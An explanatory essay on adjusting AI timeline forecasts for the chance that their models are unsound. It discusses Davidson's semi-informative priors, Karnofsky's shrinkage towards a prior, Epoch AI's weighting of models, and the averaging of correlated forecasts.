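Ord and colleagues wrote about catastrophic risks, such as the possibility that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The correction is largest for extreme probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten steps and got a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Someone who thinks their argument is 90% likely to be sound, and who would put the chance at 20% if it isn't, should say 2.4%, six times their figure.

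An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In 1954 an American nuclear test, Castle Bravo, released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. For an AI forecast, the theory might be that enough computation will produce AGI, and the model might treat computation and algorithms as separate factors. Calculation errors are common. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use, and the first *AI 2027* timelines model contained a programming error. Suppose a forecaster gives the theory an 80% chance of being adequate, the model a 70% chance if the theory is adequate, and the calculations a 90% chance of being correct. The whole argument then has about a 50% chance of being sound.

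"Adequate" here means good enough for the question. Frisch and Peierls's calculation was adequate to show that a bomb was practicable but not to determine how much uranium it needed. The same model of AI timelines can therefore deserve a high P(sound) for a range of several decades and a low one for a particular year.

What a forecaster should believe if the model is wrong also depends on how it is wrong. If algorithms improve faster than Cotra assumed in Bio Anchors, AGI will probably come sooner than she forecast. It will probably come later if larger training runs stop helping. A forecaster has to average over these possibilities, which is harder than recalling what they believed before seeing the model.

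### Choosing a fallback

A fallback could come from the record of other ambitious research projects. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how many researchers and how much computation the field has used, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by 2036.

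A standard answer is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n failures, the chance of success in the next one is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures by 2020, the chance is 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036. Davidson rejected the rule because it also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten.

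He replaced the 50% with a first-year chance of 1/N, which the forecaster chooses by looking at comparable projects. With his preferred setting for how fast failure lowers the estimate, the chance of success in the next m years, after n years of failure, is:

m / (N − 1 + n + m)

If N is 300, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's 20%. Davidson used four groups of comparable cases to choose N:

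| Comparable cases | First-year chance |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

He found the first group most relevant. It includes 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. He lowered the cautious figure because a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed. The conjectures had the best data but the least in common with AGI. He settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. That range gives a probability of AGI by 2036 between 1.5% and 8.9%.

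Davidson also measured effort in other units. Counting each 1% increase in total research effort as a trial raised his central estimate from 4% to 8%, and counting each 1% increase in the largest training run raised it to 15%. He combined the three versions, put 10% of the initial weight on AGI being impossible, and got 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high estimates for 2036 were 1% and 18%.

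Part of this can now be checked. Davidson calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025, his 8% estimate would fall to 4.6%. Under his cautious spending assumption, the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. With cheaper chips, this assumption implied about 2,000 times as much computation in 2036 as in 2020. At the growth rate Epoch AI measured, 3.6x a year, that increase took six years instead of 16.

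This boom hardly changes the estimate. In the version that counts computation from 1956, his central inputs gave 7% with cautious spending and 13% with aggressive spending. A rough recalculation, not in his report, gives about 10% after adding the growth since 2020 and assuming another ten years at the same pace. The estimate changes little because faster growth increases both the number of trials before 2036 and the number that have already failed.

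Davidson's framework excludes all evidence about how close AI is to AGI, which he listed as a weakness. It therefore leaves out the fact that AI systems can finish tasks that take a person a working week. Someone who stops trusting a timelines model still knows what current systems can do, so Davidson's 4.6% is too low as a fallback for most people today.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the framework, called the method "useless", arguing that AGI has no clear "first trial" and that nobody can give one a sensible probability. Davidson's partial answer is that a forecaster can start from the chance of success within 50 or 100 years, which makes the result almost the same whether a trial lasts a month or a year. But the forecaster still has to decide which projects resemble AGI, and Davidson accepts that reasonable people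 could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He wanted to test the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter, but left that for future work.

The framework is more convincing as a reply to the common argument that AGI must be far away because researchers have failed to build it for so long. If the yearly chance starts at 1 in 300, 64 years of failure lower it only to 1 in 364. A much lower probability requires either other evidence or an expectation, before research began, that AGI would take many centuries.

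### Shrinking towards a prior

Karnofsky proposed a different correction in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), while working on how to compare charities. He argued that it is a mistake to act on the result of a formula full of guesses without first adjusting it towards a prior, which is what you would have expected before making the calculation. The rougher the estimate, the larger the adjustment should be.

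If the errors in the estimate and the prior follow bell curves, the adjusted value is:

adjusted value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior

w = (prior's typical error)² / [(prior's typical error)² + (estimate's typical error)²]

Suppose a forecaster's prior is a wait of 60 years, give or take 30, and a calculation gives 20 years. If the calculation's typical error is 15 years, w is 0.8 and the adjusted wait is 28 years. With a typical error of 30 years it is 40, and with 60 years it is 52. (Bell curves fit waiting times only roughly, because a wait can't be negative.)

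Shrinkage is most useful when someone has picked the estimate from many. The most impressive of a hundred rough estimates probably looks impressive partly because of error, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) treats Karnofsky's adjustment as a proposed solution. The same selection affects AI forecasts, because people repeat striking dates more often than dull ones.

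The main difficulty is finding the prior. A charity evaluator can look at how well hundreds of programmes have worked, but there are no past AGIs to look at. If two forecasters both calculate a wait of 20 years, but have priors of 30 and 100 years, their adjusted waits are 25 and 60 years when the prior and the calculation are equally uncertain. Their disagreement comes from the prior, which has less evidence behind it than the calculation. Karnofsky himself thought that people could rarely make the adjustment well with an explicit formula. He may be right, but an informal adjustment is harder for others to check.

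Shrinking a forecast towards no change can also make it less accurate. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, started with the idea that an uncertain forecaster should predict less change. They dropped it because a smaller change isn't always the cautious choice. If a poor country has just removed large barriers to trade and investment, for example, a forecaster has good reason to expect faster growth. Solar costs fell faster than their historical trend, so a forecaster who shrank that trend towards zero would have been further off than one who extrapolated it. The prior for a fast-moving technology should probably be that the trend continues, rather than that nothing changes.

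### One long chain or many arguments

In 2014 Karnofsky contrasted two ways of making a decision. In sequence thinking, a person builds one chain of reasoning and accepts its result. In cluster thinking, the person weighs several separate lines of argument and limits each one's influence according to how reliable it seems.

Suppose a compute model gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2036, a prior based on past projects gives 5%, a survey gives 20% and a panel of forecasters gives 25%. With equal weights, the average is 27.5%. If a mistake in the model raises its figure to 99%, the average rises only to about 37%, but someone who relied on the model alone would be almost certain of AGI by 2036. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* also argues that people should be more hesitant to act when they are less sure of the reasoning, even if the calculated probability is the same.

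But several weak arguments can together outweigh a strong one. In early 1940, most arguments counted against an atomic bomb, including that nobody had separated uranium-235 in quantity and that no such weapon had ever existed. Giving each argument equal weight would have left Frisch and Peierls's one short chain of reasoning with little influence. James Chadwick responded to the conflicting evidence by organising new measurements, which was better than any way of averaging it.

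If a government delays its preparations because it doubts a forecast of AGI by 2036, it is acting as though AGI will come later. Whether it is safer to risk preparing too late than too early depends on what the preparations cost and what happens if they aren't ready in time.

### How forecasters weigh their models

In an unusually open review published in 2023, Epoch AI examined five models of AI timelines and asked eight staff members how much they trusted each. The models did not all use the same definition of AGI or transformative AI.

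| Model | Chance by 2050 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | 47% | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 0.28 |
| Past changes in how fast the economy grows | 8% | 0.16 |
| Rate of major insights in AI | 8% | 0.03 |
| Copying a human brain in software | 25% | 0.03 |

The weighted average was 27% by 2050, with a median date of 2089. The staff disagreed about the weights. One person gave Bio Anchors 0.83 and another gave it 0.14. The first person's weights for the five models give about 41% by 2050, and the second person's give about 16%. The weights must add up to one, so the average assumes that one of the five models is roughly right.

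Judgement-based forecasts gave earlier dates than the models. Epoch AI's weighted combination of five such forecasts, including those from Metaculus and Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, had a median of 2045. Epoch AI suggests that the forecasters were relying on information that none of the models contained.

In December 2025, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo each explained how they had adjusted the output of a shared model to make a personal forecast. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for the full automation of coding at an AI company. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

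Lifland cited his experience with the team's previous model. It had given him December 2028 for a similar milestone, but he had chosen 2030, which he now thought looked more accurate. This time he made a smaller allowance for mistakes because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly.

Kokotajlo's intuition was that full automation of coding was no more than five years away. This conflicted with the model, and he mostly went with the model, though he kept some weight on his intuition because it had served him well over the previous decade. He didn't trust the model very much, but he trusted no other single method more.

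Eleven months later, both adjustments look as if they may have gone the wrong way. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI able to replace all human researchers, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody slowed development. If so, Lifland's unadjusted date was closer than his adjusted one, and Kokotajlo should have given his intuition more weight. But the outcome is still unknown, so this only compares old forecasts with new ones, as Lifland did when he judged his earlier adjustment a success.

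There is some reason to expect unknown mistakes to make a short forecast too early, because a five-year forecast can be at most five years too long but decades too short. This asymmetry supports a longer tail of late dates, as in Lifland's change from 2062 to 2085, more clearly than a later median.

The formula from Ord and colleagues is also a reason to move the median. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 and has an 80% chance of being sound, and the fallback estimate for that date is 20%. Because the fallback is below 50%, the combined chance drops to 44% and the median moves past 2030. If the fallback were 70%, the combined chance would be 54% and the median would move earlier.

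Tests elsewhere are some reason for caution about adjusting a model's output intuitively. Armstrong and colleagues report that avoiding unstructured adjustments cut forecast errors by 64%, though that figure comes from a single paper. Lifland's changes were more structured than most because he listed every adjustment he had considered.

### When averaging helps

The evidence for combining forecasts is broader. In the same review, combining different kinds of methods reduced errors by 15% on average across 14 papers, and combining dissimilar causal models reduced them by 22% across five papers. Like the tests of simple methods, this evidence comes mostly from forecasts with known outcomes and plenty of data.

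Correlated errors limit the benefit, as they do when a forecaster multiplies several factors. For n forecasts, each with a typical error of σ and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the average has a typical error of:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging ten forecasts cuts the typical error by 68% if their errors are independent, but by only 9% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, averaging a thousand forecasts would do little better than averaging ten, and no number of them would reduce the error more than 1.25 independent forecasts would.

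AI timelines models share many inputs. Davidson's framework in its basic form ignores how the brain works, but its compute-based version used Cotra's draft projections for the price of computation and her high figure for spending, so that version isn't a fully independent check on her Bio Anchors report. Bio Anchors and Davidson's framework together had 78% of the weight in Epoch AI's average. The judgement-based forecasts overlap even more. One was Cotra's revised forecast, which she derived from Bio Anchors, and the other forecasters could have read the same models.

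The method of averaging matters too. Epoch AI took an ordinary weighted average of the models' probabilities, because each model starts from different assumptions and its weight is the probability that those assumptions are right. For personal forecasts, which already combine many considerations, it averaged the logarithms of the odds. With forecasts of 60% and 5%, an ordinary average gives 32.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 22%. Epoch AI warned that its results for models depended even more on the averaging method than on the weights.

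Averaging forecasters' dates can produce a date that none of them thinks likely. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI around 2030 because they think larger training runs will be enough, and another expects it around 2090 because they think researchers need several new ideas. The average is 2060. Averaging their probabilities year by year keeps both possibilities, and shows that the question to investigate is whether larger training runs will be enough.

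### What the estimate is for

An estimate deserves the most weight when its conclusion would hold even if its inputs were badly wrong. Estimates that something is possible often meet this test, as did Frisch and Peierls's claim that an atomic bomb was practicable. A claim that something is impossible needs the same margin for error, and Campbell's calculation for a Moon rocket went wrong because it covered only one wasteful design.

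A forecaster who calculates a range of dates has to say whether it is a best guess or a bound. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* presents a distribution that its author, replying to a critic, described as an upper bound on the computation needed, not his all-things-considered view. He lowered it by a few orders of magnitude to get his own estimate, which centred on 10³² FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a typical error of three orders of magnitude either way. That error moves the date by three years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or by six years if it grows by half an order of magnitude a year. A reader who mistook the upper bound for his forecast would have expected transformative AI years later than he did.

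A calculation that gives an inaccurate date can still show which of its inputs most needs measuring, though it can't reveal an input that it leaves out. In Bio Anchors, that input was algorithmic progress, which researchers could measure better without agreeing on when AGI would arrive.

A simple estimate is least reliable when it is used to name a single year. If a model is sound and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, even the most likely year has only about a 4% chance of being right. Doubts about the model lower that chance further, so a forecaster should give that year almost no weight by itself and use the whole distribution.

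An unreliable model can be wrong in either direction, so a model's weakness is not a reason to expect a later date. The mistakes in Bio Anchors' growth rates, for example, made its date too late. Many people still reason that because nobody can be sure the model is right, nothing unusual will happen, which Alexander calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He treats Bio Anchors' successors as small updates that turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty.

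In the first example, the model gave a 60% chance and was as likely as not to be sound. Ignoring the possibility that it is unsound amounts to setting the fallback, the chance that applies in that case, to zero. That requires its own argument, and the overall estimate is still 30%. A government that would prepare for AGI at a 10% chance should therefore prepare whether the fallback is zero, 15% or 40%, but one that would act only above 40% needs to estimate the fallback first.
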